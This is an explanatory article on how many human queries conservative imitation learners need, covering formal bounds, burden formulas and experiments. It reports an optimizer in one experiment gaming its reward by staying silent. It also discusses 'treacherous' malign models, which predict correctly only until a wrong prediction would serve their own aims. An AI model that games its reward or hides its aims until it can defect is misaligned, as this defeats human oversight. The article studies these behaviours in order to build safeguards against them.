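# The human query burden of conservative imitation learning

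## What conservative imitators ask of people, and how the burden is measured

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by copying a demonstrator, usually a person. Engineers use it when showing the right behaviour is easier than writing a formula that scores it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives robotic grasping as an example. The learner produces a policy, a rule that assigns each situation an action or a set of probabilities over actions. In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, the learner receives a fixed set of recordings and fits a policy that predicts the demonstrator's actions from what the demonstrator saw.

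A conservative imitator needs the demonstrator to remain available while it acts. It holds several candidate models of the demonstrator, acts alone only as far as all the plausible ones allow, and otherwise asks the demonstrator to decide. Each such request is a query. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved that under certain assumptions such a system will seldom cause events that the demonstrator would hardly ever have caused. That guarantee requires people to answer the queries. How much of their attention this takes, and whether the burden would keep such systems from being used, depends first on what one counts.

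### Why small copying errors grow

Unlike a photo classifier's answers, an imitator's actions affect what it meets next. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) considered a policy that errs with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator visits. Over T decisions, one would expect about Tε errors, but they showed that the extra cost can grow as T²ε, because a single mistake may lead to situations that the recordings never covered.

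*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the sum behind the quadratic growth of error with task length. If the learner has error rate ε and never recovers from a mistake, a mistake at the first step spoils all T steps, a mistake at the second spoils T−1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is Tε + (T−1)ε(1−ε) + … + ε(1−ε)^(T−1). With an error rate of one in a thousand, this is about 4.9 steps for a task of 100 decisions and about 368 for a task of 1,000, or some 75 times as many spoiled steps for a task ten times as long.

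Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) demonstrate this effect in two video games in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They trained a program to steer a kart around a track that floats in space. Adding more recordings of human laps did not make it fall off less often, because the laps were much alike and did not show how to recover from the program's mistakes. Their Mario player got stuck against obstacles because its demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them. Their remedy, DAgger (for dataset aggregation), lets the learner act, collects the demonstrator's choice for every situation the learner reaches, and retrains on all the data gathered so far. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell. If the demonstrator can recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps, the extra cost under DAgger grows only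 in proportion to the number of steps in the task, T.

Agents built on language models have the same problem. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, found that software-repair agents drift further from the situations their expert encountered as a task goes on. In one run, the learner spent 29 turns failing to locate a bug before a stronger model took over and fixed it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that language models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes, and that increasing model size did not fix this in models without a separate reasoning phase.

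Theorists have since narrowed the claim. Foster and colleagues proved that behaviour cloning can achieve linear growth without live questions if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, one policy serves for every step, and training uses the logarithmic loss (a penalty on giving low probability to what the demonstrator did). Their main results also assume realizability, meaning the correct model of the demonstrator is among those the learner considers. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that task length strongly affects behaviour cloning and suggests that a failure of realizability may be a deeper cause than a shortage of data. In robotics and other continuous control, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that errors can compound exponentially whatever the learning procedure.

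The quadratic penalty therefore does not always apply, and the case for keeping a demonstrator on call is strongest where those favourable conditions fail. The case is also strong where the environment cannot be restarted, as when a sales representative writes to a client and makes a bad first impression. Cohen and colleagues observe that earlier theory assumed restarts, so that a program could crash one car and receive another.

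### One decision with three models

Suppose a program answers clients in that representative's place. A client wants a lower price, and the program can offer a discount or refuse. Three models of the representative are still plausible given her past replies.

| Model of the representative | Offer a discount | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lowest value | 0.5 | 0.3 |

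The imitator takes the lowest value in each column. It offers the discount on its own with probability 0.5 and refuses with probability 0.3. It queries the representative, who then decides, with the remaining probability of 0.2.

Now assume that model B is correct. The client gets a discount with probability 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.62, compared with 0.6 if she had handled the client herself. The deviation is small because the lowest value in a column cannot exceed her true probability, as long as the correct model is in the table. The imitator acting alone is therefore never more likely to take an action than she would be, and it never takes an action that she would never take. With queries included, an action can be at most 1.2 times as likely as under her control. This limit multiplies over successive decisions, reaching about 6.2 after ten decisions at this level of disagreement, so the bound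 stays tight over a long task only if the models come to agree.

Queries result from disagreement between the models, not from randomness in the demonstrator. Had all three models given 0.6 and 0.4, the minima would have summed to one and the program would never have asked, even though the representative's own choice is nearly random. A fourth model that gave 0.1 to the discount and 0.9 to the refusal would lower the minima to 0.1 and 0.3 and raise the query probability from 0.2 to 0.6. The designer sets a caution parameter, alpha, which determines whether such an outlier counts. A smaller alpha includes less likely models. Adding a model can never raise the minima, so extra caution always means at least as many queries in a given situation.

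The method's weakness is that it assumes realizability, meaning that at least one of its models describes the representative correctly. Suppose the company forbade all discounts this morning and none of the three models allows for that. The representative would now always refuse, but the program would still offer a discount half the time without asking, because its models make fairly similar predictions. Cohen and colleagues concede that some mismatch between a computational model and a real person will always remain.

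### What a count of queries leaves out

Their theorem implies that, with the correct model in the class, queries become less frequent over time, though they may never stop. Theorists aim for sublinear growth, meaning that the total number of queries grows more slowly than the number of decisions. If the total grew with the square root, 10,000 decisions would produce 100 queries and a million decisions would produce 1,000. The query rate, or the share of decisions that lead to a query, would fall from 1% to 0.1%. But the workload of the person answering depends on queries per hour, and a system that made its first million decisions in a day would send that person 1,000 queries that day.

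"Number of queries" can stand for any of several quantities, and they come apart easily.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Total queries | Requests over a whole run | How long each takes, and whether they come in clusters |
| Query rate | Share of decisions that lead to a request | How many decisions an hour holds |
| Context switches | Handovers of control between system and person | How long the person stays in control |
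| Human minutes | Time spent switching over and deciding | Time spent ready but unasked |
| Waiting time | Time the system stands still until someone responds | What the interruption costs the person |
| Hours on call | Time during which someone must be reachable | How much work arrives |

The number of queries alone doesn't measure how much human time they take. In the kart experiment, Ross and colleagues gathered about 1,000 labels a lap, or about 15,000 over 15 rounds. At the game's five steering updates a second, that is 50 minutes of driving. If each query were instead a client's email that took two minutes to answer, the same number would take 500 working hours. Time on call can also far exceed the time spent helping. If a warehouse robot needs help twice in an eight-hour night, for a minute each time, somebody has to stay awake all night to give two minutes of help.

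The burden also depends on who decides when help is needed. Conservative imitators are robot-gated, meaning that the system calls for a person. Under human-gated control, a person watches the system and steps in when they see fit. A human-gated system may therefore record zero queries while taking up someone's full attention. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) argue in *ThriftyDAgger* that constant watching cannot work when a few people look after many robots, so they built a robot-gated method.

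### The burden formula

The same paper defines the burden on the human supervisor, who is the demonstrator under another name, as

B = C × (L + I).

C is the expected number of interventions in an episode, counted as switches from the system's control to the person's. I is the expected number of actions the person takes in one intervention. L is the total latency of switching in both directions, which is the time needed to drop other work, take over and understand the situation, plus the time needed to hand control back. The unit is the timestep, in which the person can take one action.

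Suppose two systems each make 24 queries in an episode, where a timestep lasts one second and switching control to the person and back takes 30 seconds in all. The first system spreads out its queries, so the person takes control 24 times for one action each. Its burden is 24 × (30 + 1) = 744 seconds, or more than twelve minutes. The second groups its queries into three interventions of eight actions each, so its burden is 3 × (30 + 8) = 114 seconds, or under two minutes. If switching took no time, both burdens would be 24 seconds.

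An earlier version of the formula, in *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), uses a different convention, which matters when comparing figures across papers. It is B = L × C + D, where L is the latency of a single switch, C counts switches in either direction, and D is the total number of supervisor actions. In the paper's example, a supervisor who takes over ten times for two actions each spends 20L + 20 units of time, and one who takes over twice for ten actions each spends 4L + 20. The two formulas agree once the latency of a single switch is doubled and the number of switches is halved.

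Both versions of the formula measure little besides human minutes. They do not count waiting, because the LazyDAgger paper assumes that the task can pause until the person arrives, which is reasonable for a robot folding cloth but not for a car in moving traffic. They also omit time on call and the time a person spends watching under human-gated control, so they greatly underestimate the burden of a human-gated system. Hoque and colleagues partly address these omissions in their experiments by reporting interventions, human actions and the robots' idle time separately.

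ThriftyDAgger also differs from a conservative imitator in what determines how often it asks for help. The user chooses the share of timesteps on which the robot may ask, such as 1%, based on the person's availability, and the program sets its thresholds for novelty and risk to match. The paper suggests a lower share at night, when fewer operators are around. In a conservative imitator, the disagreement between models determines how often it asks, and the designer learns the number of queries only afterwards. The designer could cap that number, but the system would then have to act alone in cases where its models disagree, and the bound on its deviation would no longer hold.

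### When human attention is the binding cost

A constraint is binding if it would stop deployment before any other. A large demand on people may not be binding if something else would stop deployment earlier, and even a small demand may be the binding one. One can test this by relaxing one constraint at a time and checking whether the system can then do more.

The two systems in the episodes above made the same number of queries, but one person can support far more episodes with one than with the other. Suppose the person gives an hour of attention and the available computers can run 20 episodes in that hour. The system with scattered queries takes 744 seconds of attention per episode, so human attention limits it to four complete episodes, and most of the computing capacity goes unused. The other system takes 114 seconds per episode, so the person could support 31, and computing capacity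 becomes the limit.

Computing power, rather than human queries, may therefore be the main burden. A conservative imitator has to update the weights of all its models and compare the plausible ones at every decision. Cohen and colleagues mention all linear-time programs as one possible class of models, which makes the imitator computable in principle but still far too demanding to run in practice. When the demonstrator is itself a machine, the whole burden is computational. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained software agents of 4 and 8 billion parameters by querying a 30-billion-parameter model, rather than a person, for the right action at every turn. A safety guarantee based on that arrangement would depend on how trustworthy the larger model is.

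The other possible limiting factor, besides human attention, is the demonstrator's skill. Foster and colleagues measure an imitator against its expert and do not assume that the expert is good. If the sales representative handles clients badly, a faithful copy will too, however many hours she spends demonstrating. On tasks that no available person can do well, skill would limit the imitator before attention did.

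These limits also affect one another. More computing power lets the designer include more models, which makes it more likely that the correct one is among them. But each model starts with a prior weight, its probability before any data arrive, and the weights must sum to one. Including more models usually leaves less weight for the correct one, and Cohen and colleagues prove an upper bound on querying that rises as that weight falls.

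## The query bound for a Bayesian imitator

That upper bound is specific to one algorithm, which turns the table of three sales-representative models into a learning procedure. Cohen and colleagues start it with a finite or countably infinite list of demonstrator models, each with a positive prior weight. A model may be random and may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the method works even if situations never repeat and the environment never restarts.

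### One decision, step by step

At each decision, the imitator does the following:

1. It computes each model's posterior weight. This is the prior weight multiplied by the probability the model gave to every action the demonstrator has chosen so far, rescaled so that all the weights sum to one. Actions the imitator chose itself are left out, since they are no evidence about the demonstrator.
2. It ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least alpha times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The models it keeps are the top models.
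3. As in the sales table, it takes each action with the lowest probability that any top model gives it.
4. With the remaining probability, written θ, it queries the demonstrator, and her answer counts as evidence from then on.

Step 3 adapts an idea from an earlier reward-seeking agent, defined in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). That agent picks the policy with the best expected reward under the least favourable of its world-models.

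Suppose step 2 tests four models with posterior weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. If alpha is 0.1, the first two pass and the third fails, because 0.08 is less than a tenth of 0.98. If alpha is 0.01, all four pass. The highest-ranked model always passes, and at most 1/alpha models can pass, because the nth-ranked model never has more than 1/n of the combined weight of the first n.

The imitator learns about the demonstrator only from her answers, and similar models take many answers to tell apart. Suppose the three models in the sales table start with equal weights, B is correct and alpha is 0.01. On average, it takes about 200 answers before A is a hundred times less likely than B, and about 230 before C is. The imitator queries on one decision in five while both A and C remain, and on one in ten once only one of them does. Lowering alpha to 10⁻¹⁴ raises the number of answers needed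 to about 1,400 for A and 1,600 for C. This alpha is a trillion times smaller but requires only about seven times as many answers, because the evidence from successive answers multiplies.

### The two theorems

The first theorem limits querying. Add up θ³ over all decisions, without end. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected total is at most

S = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of available actions and w is the prior weight on the truth.

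The second theorem concerns safety. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the correct model stays among the top models forever. If w is 1/1,000 and α is 1/100,000, the chance that the imitator ever drops the correct model is at most 1%. The proof uses the reciprocal of the correct model's posterior weight, which starts at 1/w. An answer from the demonstrator never raises the reciprocal's expected value, and the reciprocal stays the same when the imitator acts alone. Because it is also non-negative, its chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α/w. Until it does, the correct model's weight is above α, so the model passes the test in step 2.

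The second theorem is useful only if α is well below w, but the bound in the first grows with the cube of 1/α. To keep the chance of dropping the correct model at 1%, the designer must set α to w/100, which makes the bound S about 24 × |A| × 10⁶ / w⁴. Halving the prior weight on the correct model therefore multiplies the bound by sixteen. At a fixed prior weight, reducing the accepted chance of dropping it from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the bound by a thousand. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on the fourth power of 1/w a weakness of their approach.

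A finite sum of cubes still allows infinitely many queries. If θ were 1/√t at decision t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6 over all time, but the expected number of queries would grow without limit, reaching about 2,000 in the first million decisions and 20,000 in the first hundred million. The theorem rules out a query probability that stays above some fixed level forever, but a human may still need to be available indefinitely.

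### Where the cube comes from

The proof starts with an easier problem, in which the learner sees every action the demonstrator takes. Cohen and colleagues show that a weighted blend of the top models has an expected total squared error of at most 6/w + 3. They then bound the error of each top model separately. Comparing the blend with and without a given model recovers that model's prediction. But the model may make up as little as a fraction α of the blend, so an error in the blends can be magnified by 1/α, or 1/α² after squaring. The proof allows for this magnification in each of up to 1/α top models, which adds the third factor of 1/α.

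The number of actions enters the bound because θ is a sum with one shortfall per action. The result so far is a bound on θ². But in the real problem, the imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only when it queries, which happens with probability θ. This extra factor of θ turns the bound on θ² into a bound on θ³.

Much of the bound's looseness comes from treating as many as 1/α models as if each were as wrong as its weight permits. Cohen and colleagues call their derivation fairly circuitous and do not know whether the cubic dependence on α can be improved.

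### From a sum of cubes to a number of queries

Anyone planning staff needs a number of queries rather than a sum of cubes. The expected number of queries in T decisions is the expected sum of θ. By Hölder's inequality, the average of θ cannot exceed the cube root of the average of θ³, so

expected queries in T decisions ≤ T^(2/3) × S^(1/3).

Cohen and colleagues take the same step inside a later proof. The bound is sublinear in the number of decisions, T, and ten times as many decisions raise the ceiling on queries only 4.6 times. Dividing the bound by T gives a ceiling on the query rate of (S/T)^(1/3). Until T exceeds S, this ceiling is no lower than 100%, so the bound allows a query at every decision. Guaranteeing a query rate of at most 10% takes 1,000 × S decisions, and guaranteeing at most 1% takes 1,000,000 × S.

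The table applies these formulas to a choice between two actions, with alpha set so that the imitator has at most a 1% chance of ever dropping the correct model.

| Prior weight on the truth | Alpha | Decisions before the bound has any force (S) | Decisions before it guarantees a 1% query rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.005 | 9.6 × 10⁸ | 9.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1/10 | 0.001 | 5.0 × 10¹¹ | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1/1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
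| 1/1,000,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 4.8 × 10³¹ | 4.8 × 10³⁷ |

The first row describes an imitator that initially assigns the correct model a probability of 1/2. At one decision per second, the bound would not limit queries at all for the first 30 years, and it would guarantee a query rate of at most 1% only after 30 million years, so an employer could not use it to plan staffing.

The same S appears in the safety guarantee for events that the demonstrator would rarely cause. If Q is the query ceiling T^(2/3) × S^(1/3), the proof implies that the limit on the imitator's probability of causing such an event is below 1 only if the demonstrator's own probability is under e^(−Q). For 100 decisions in the first row of the table, Q is about 21,000. A much simpler argument gives a stronger guarantee. Having the option to query can at most double an action's probability, so 100 decisions can multiply an event's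 probability by at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

The guarantee about actions the demonstrator would never take is much stronger, because it does not depend on S. It holds as long as the correct model is among the top models.

The comparison of events also requires that neither the environment nor the demonstrator react to the record of who made which decision, a condition Cohen and colleagues call fairness. A client who writes differently after learning that a program answered would violate it, as would a representative whose replies become careless after a morning of queries. Her workload can therefore affect whether the safety guarantee holds, as well as the staffing budget.

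### The travel agency experiment

Cohen and colleagues also ran the algorithm on a small simulated problem, where it queried far less than the bound allows. The demonstrator works for a travel agency with three clients. When a client wants a restaurant, she decides whether it should have each of four features: many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and a photogenic setting. For each client, she chooses each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible demonstrators, all in the model class. The 17 actions are the 16 combinations of features and doing nothing when no client has written. A client quits when some other set of preferences explains the recommendations more than a hundred times better than the client's own.

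With alpha at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made 486.75 ± 52.63 queries in 32,768 steps, over 20 runs with different random seeds, and no client quit.

This is a query rate of about 1.5%, but most of the steps required no decision. At the frequencies given for the three clients, nobody writes on five steps out of eight, and every model then predicts no action. A client needs a recommendation on the remaining steps, roughly 12,300, and the imitator queried on about 4% of those. The 4% figure is the better guide for a workplace, where nobody would count idle time between requests as decisions.

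Cohen and colleagues illustrate how cautious this setting was with the imitator's state after 1,000 steps of one run. For the second client, there was a 2/9 probability that the demonstrator would ask for a Michelin star and a photogenic setting, and neither of the other features. Under a rival model that differed in one feature, the probability was 1/9. The evidence had already made the rival about four million times less likely than the true model, but it still counted as a top model. The imitator therefore chose that combination on its own only half as often as the demonstrator would.

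The published posterior weights are consistent with a uniform prior, which gives w = 1/531,441 and S of about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The theorem's upper bound is then about 6 × 10¹⁹ queries over 32,768 steps, or nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ per step. The second theorem is more useful here, since it limits the chance of ever dropping the correct model to at most about five in a billion.

A rough calculation explains why the actual number was so small. When the true probability of a yes is 2/3 and a rival hypothesis puts it at 1/3, each answer either doubles or halves the odds in favour of the truth. Doublings are twice as common, so the odds gain an average of one net doubling every three answers. Bringing the rival's posterior probability below 10⁻¹⁴ takes 47 doublings, or about 140 answers. Three clients need about 420, and somewhat more in practice because the slowest of a client's features determines when the queries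 stop, which fits the measured average of 487 well.

The same calculation shows that the bound is much more sensitive to α than the experiment is. If the designer accepted a 1% chance of dropping the correct model, α could rise to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. S would fall by a factor of nearly 10¹⁹, but the number of answers needed per client would fall only from about 140 to 80. In this problem, the query count grows with the logarithm of 1/α, not with the cube of 1/α as the bound does.

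Little of the gap comes from the proof allowing for 10¹⁴ top models when the class contains only 531,441. Using the real number would lower S to about 10⁴², which is still useless. More of the gap comes from the theorem having to cover every countable model class, including classes whose members behave identically until some rare situation separates them. In the travel agency, by contrast, every answer about a client is evidence about all four of that client's features.

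The experiment therefore shows that the bound can be far too pessimistic, but not that conservative imitators generally need few queries. The imitator needed about 160 queries per client to learn four numbers, each with three possible values. If the agency had 30 clients with unrelated tastes, the prior weight on the truth would fall to 3⁻¹²⁰, and alpha would have to fall with it to keep the same safety margin. By the calculation above, each client would then need about 650 answers instead of 140, so ten times as many clients would need nearly fifty times as many answers in total. A separate imitator for each client would avoid most of this increase, but only if the designer knew in advance that the clients were unrelated.

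### Raising the prior weight, and getting it wrong

Cohen and colleagues suggest, informally, that pre-training could weaken the quartic dependence. The demonstrator makes the first N decisions herself, and the designer uses the resulting posterior as the new prior. If half the models confidently predict one action and half another, her choice nearly doubles the weight on the true model. Twenty such decisions could raise that weight from one in a million to near certainty. Under the burden formula, this would also use her time efficiently, since N consecutive decisions need only one handover.

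The argument fails when the models hardly disagree during those N decisions. Cohen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each rival matches the correct model except at one decision, so each demonstration eliminates only one rival. Something similar could easily happen in practice. For example, a month of routine emails shows little about how a representative would handle a client who threatens to sue, which might be the case the designer cares about most.

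Pre-training cannot make the bound practical either. Even if it raised the weight on the correct model almost to one, S would still be about 72 million for two actions and a 1% chance of dropping that model. The proof accounts for the rest of the bound's size.

Choosing alpha is difficult for a related reason. Cohen and colleagues recommend a value a few orders of magnitude below w, but the designer doesn't know which model is correct and so has to estimate w. They offer no general guidance on estimating it. A designer who believes that w is 10⁻⁴ might set alpha to 10⁻⁶. If w is really 10⁻⁷, the second theorem's guarantee doesn't apply, and the imitator may query less often because it has discarded the correct model.

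Both theorems also assume realizability. If the correct model is missing from the class, w is zero and S is infinite, yet the imitator may still stop querying. In the earlier example of the company that banned discounts, 21 refusals by the representative are enough to eliminate models A and B if the starting weights are equal and alpha is 0.01. Only model C remains, so the imitator stops querying and offers a forbidden discount on half of all occasions, indefinitely. A falling query rate is therefore reassuring only if the correct model is in the class. Cohen and colleagues think a good approximation to the demonstrator might preserve some of the safety guarantee, but they don't prove it.

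### An optimizer that has to ask

A pure imitator is at best about as good as its demonstrator. Developers who want better performance often train a system to maximize a reward while penalizing it for moving too far from a base policy, usually a model that predicts human behaviour. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which becomes infinite if the system might do something the base policy never does.

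*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that an ordinary Bayesian imitator makes a poor base policy. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator must assign some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because it cannot yet rule them out. An optimizer can seek out those actions while adding little KL divergence. The paper proves that, after any simple event that has never happened before, some policy with nearly maximal reward stays close to the Bayesian imitator. The bound on its distance does not depend on how much human data the imitator has seen.

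They tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The optimizer played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The optimizer learned to say nothing, so that the student would say nothing back. Even a budget of 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) per conversation allowed much of this behaviour. That budget would let the optimizer always do something that the base policy does once in 22,000 conversations. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real training conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. In comparisons by GPT-3.5, the untrained base model's transcripts won 85% of the time against the optimizer with this budget, and 89% against one with twice the budget.

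The proposed remedy is to use the conservative imitator as the base policy. As long as the correct model is among the top models, the imitator assigns each action a probability no higher than the demonstrator does. Any policy within a given KL distance of the imitator is therefore also within that distance of the demonstrator, and it cannot take actions the demonstrator would never take.

But the imitator's probabilities usually sum to less than one, and this shortfall forces an optimizer that must always act to diverge from the imitator. In the sales table, the lowest probabilities were 0.5 and 0.3, which sum to 0.8. Even a policy that kept those proportions would be 0.22 nats from the imitator at each decision. With a lifetime budget of 10 nats, it could make 44 such decisions. If the top models had no action in common, every policy would be infinitely far from the imitator. The optimizer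 must therefore be able to decline to act, and the paper recommends that it then ask a human if one is available.

Adding an optimizer thus does not remove the query burden and may increase it. The paper calls the continuing need for human oversight a possibly significant drawback and cites the 2022 query theorem as encouragement. That theorem covers an imitator that queries with exactly the probability left over by its top models. An optimizer instead chooses when to decline, and its search for reward may lead it into unfamiliar situations, where the models disagree more. The paper gives no query bound for the optimizer.

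### Attempts at a practical version

In his Oxford thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, Cohen (2023) notes that the imitator needs more efficient ways to measure uncertainty. He speeds up Gaussian processes, a statistical method for predicting quantities and their uncertainty, but does not produce a working imitator. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) still described their remedy as a theoretical alternative in the peer-reviewed version of the optimizer paper. No work published up to October 2026 appears to have tightened the query bound or run the imitation algorithm with neural networks.

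Most related work addresses a different version of the problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes training a neural network to approximate the average prediction of all theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. For the three sales models with equal weights, that average is 0.6 for a discount and 0.4 for a refusal. These probabilities sum to one, so the average alone never triggers a query, however much the models disagree. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) prove related Bayesian results but leave open how to turn them into practical safeguards.

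Among related algorithms that their creators have tested, the closest is the one in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025). It uses the output probabilities of several models to either produce an output or abstain. Its risk is competitive with that of the safest models in the group. The paper reports tests on synthetic distributions and image generation. The algorithm needs the safe models to overlap in what they produce, just as a conservative imitator can act alone only where its top models overlap. But no demonstrator steps in when the algorithm abstains, so its abstentions do not measure human workload.

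The obvious approximation is to train several neural networks and treat them as the top models. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues consider this a possible step in the right direction. But where catastrophe is possible, they would want a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant kind of demonstrator that is plausible given the data. A gap in that coverage can reduce queries as well as safety, because the missing model's predictions are never compared with the others.

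## How the query count depends on the prior

Adding models to avoid such gaps in coverage usually lowers the correct model's prior weight. On the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety, researchers debated how many extra queries this requires after Michael Cohen presented the imitation paper there in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). The title refers to the worry that a search for accurate predictors might select a program that has its own aims and predicts correctly only until a wrong prediction would serve them. The participants called such programs treacherous or malign models. These models are the hardest wrong ones to eliminate because they match the correct model on ordinary decisions.

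### One dissenter per decision

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a hard case in which the demonstrator is deterministic. There are N models, one of them correct, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. At one decision, which nobody can identify beforehand, all the bad models predict the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, a different bad model disagrees with the rest. The table shows the case for N = 4, where the demonstrator always chooses action a and the bad models all predict the catastrophic action at the third decision.

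| Decision | Correct model | Bad model 1 | Bad model 2 | Bad model 3 | Effect of a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | a | a | Eliminates model 1 |
| 2 | a | a | b | a | Eliminates model 2 |
| 3 | a | b | b | b | Eliminates model 3 |
| 4 | a | a | a | b | No query needed |

In every row, one model disagrees with the other three, and in the third row that model is correct. An imitator that cannot tell these cases apart has to query whenever any model disagrees, and Christiano concluded that it would query on all N decisions. Cohen replied that the decisions are not quite symmetrical, because earlier answers eliminate some of the bad models, but he accepted the conclusion. An exact count gives at most N − 1 queries, and about N/2 on average if the dangerous decision is equally likely to be any of the N.

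If all N models start with equal weight, the correct one has a prior weight p of 1/N, so the number of queries grows as 1/p. Cohen added that the bound he had proved is worse, because it grows as the fourth power of 1/p. Christiano thought that p was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴). At that value, 1/p queries would be infeasible unless other evidence had first raised the weight.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies learners that may answer "I don't know" but may never be wrong. Its simplest algorithm asks whenever the hypotheses consistent with past answers disagree. Each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis, so with N hypotheses it asks at most N − 1 times. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) gives an example where that many questions can be necessary. Suppose a manager approves exactly one of 1,048,576 possible requests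 and rejects the rest. A learner that may never be wrong could have to ask 1,048,575 times, while one that predicts rejection until it is wrong makes one error and never asks.

### Where the logarithm comes from

Error bounds for ordinary Bayesian prediction grow only with the logarithm of 1/p. Suppose a million deterministic models have equal weight, and the learner predicts whatever the weighted majority predicts. If it sees the demonstrator's choice every time, each error eliminates at least half of the surviving weight. The correct model always survives, so the surviving weight never falls below one millionth, and the learner makes fewer than 20 errors.

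A small total number of errors is no protection when a single error could be fatal, as in Christiano's case, where the majority makes at most one error and that error is the catastrophe.

A conservative imitator avoids this error by querying the human whenever any of its top models disagrees with the others. A model with a millionth of the weight is enough to trigger a query, and the answer may eliminate only that millionth. Cohen and colleagues note that when a learner predicts from only the most probable model, error bounds tend to grow with 1/p rather than log(1/p), and that their imitator resembles this case.

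Permitting even a few errors changes the count dramatically. Sayedi and colleagues prove that a learner allowed k errors needs at most (k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k+1)) queries, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. For a million hypotheses, this gives:

| Errors allowed | Queries that suffice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

With one error allowed, the learner follows the majority if fewer than 1,000 hypotheses disagree, and asks otherwise. Each question eliminates at least 1,000 hypotheses, so the learner asks at most 1,000 questions before its error. The error leaves only the hypotheses that disagreed with the majority, so the learner needs fewer than 1,000 further questions. Most of the queries in the hard case therefore serve to rule out the first error.

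### Kosoy's algorithm

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied in the forum thread with an algorithm that rules out only errors caused by malign models. Her sketch covers deterministic models and two actions, 0 and 1. The designer needs two numbers: δ, a lower limit on the correct model's prior weight, and ε, an upper limit on the combined prior weight of all malign models. The designer first discards every model with prior weight below δ.

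At each decision, the imitator adds up the prior weights of the surviving models that predict 0, and does the same for 1. If one total exceeds the other by more than ε, or if the surviving models all agree, it takes the favoured action. Otherwise it queries and eliminates the models that the answer contradicts. Cohen explained that this should be safe because malign models hold at most ε of the weight, so removing them all could not reverse a lead larger than ε.

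The number of queries depends on how much weight each answer eliminates. The imitator never rescales the weights, so their total, P, shrinks as models drop out. It queries only if the weights of the two sides are within ε of each other, so the losing side holds at least (P − ε)/2. The surviving weight is then at most (P + ε)/2, so P − ε at least halves with each query. After log₂(1/ε) queries, P is at most 2ε. Each later query eliminates at least one model of weight δ or more, which limits the later queries to at most 2ε/δ. Without the constants, this is Kosoy's estimate of log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

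If malign models hold at most a thousandth of the prior weight and the correct model holds at least a millionth, the halving phase takes about 10 queries and the second phase takes about 1,000, or 2,000 with the constant included. The table keeps δ at one millionth and varies ε.

| Weight of malign models (ε) | Halving phase | One-by-one phase (ε/δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 100,000 |
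| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 20 | 1 |

In the first row, the designer assumes nothing about malign models, and the query count returns to 1/δ. Christiano's example belongs in this row because bad models hold nearly all the weight in it. The algorithm saves queries only if most of the wrong models are harmless.

The saving also weakens the safety guarantee. If mistaken but harmless models hold 90% of the weight and the correct model holds a millionth, the imitator follows the mistaken models without asking the demonstrator, so it never gets the answer that would correct it. It can then take an action the demonstrator would never take. Kosoy assumed that predictions made without malign models are safe, and said she would like a formal justification. She had earlier called a similar assumption cheating, because a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different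 harmless model.

Christiano agreed that her sketch settled the number of queries for deterministic demonstrators. For stochastic ones, he expected something like (ε/δ)² queries, because a malign model could shift the probabilities slightly instead of predicting an obviously wrong action. In the worked example, this would raise the count from 1,000 to a million, which is again 1/δ.

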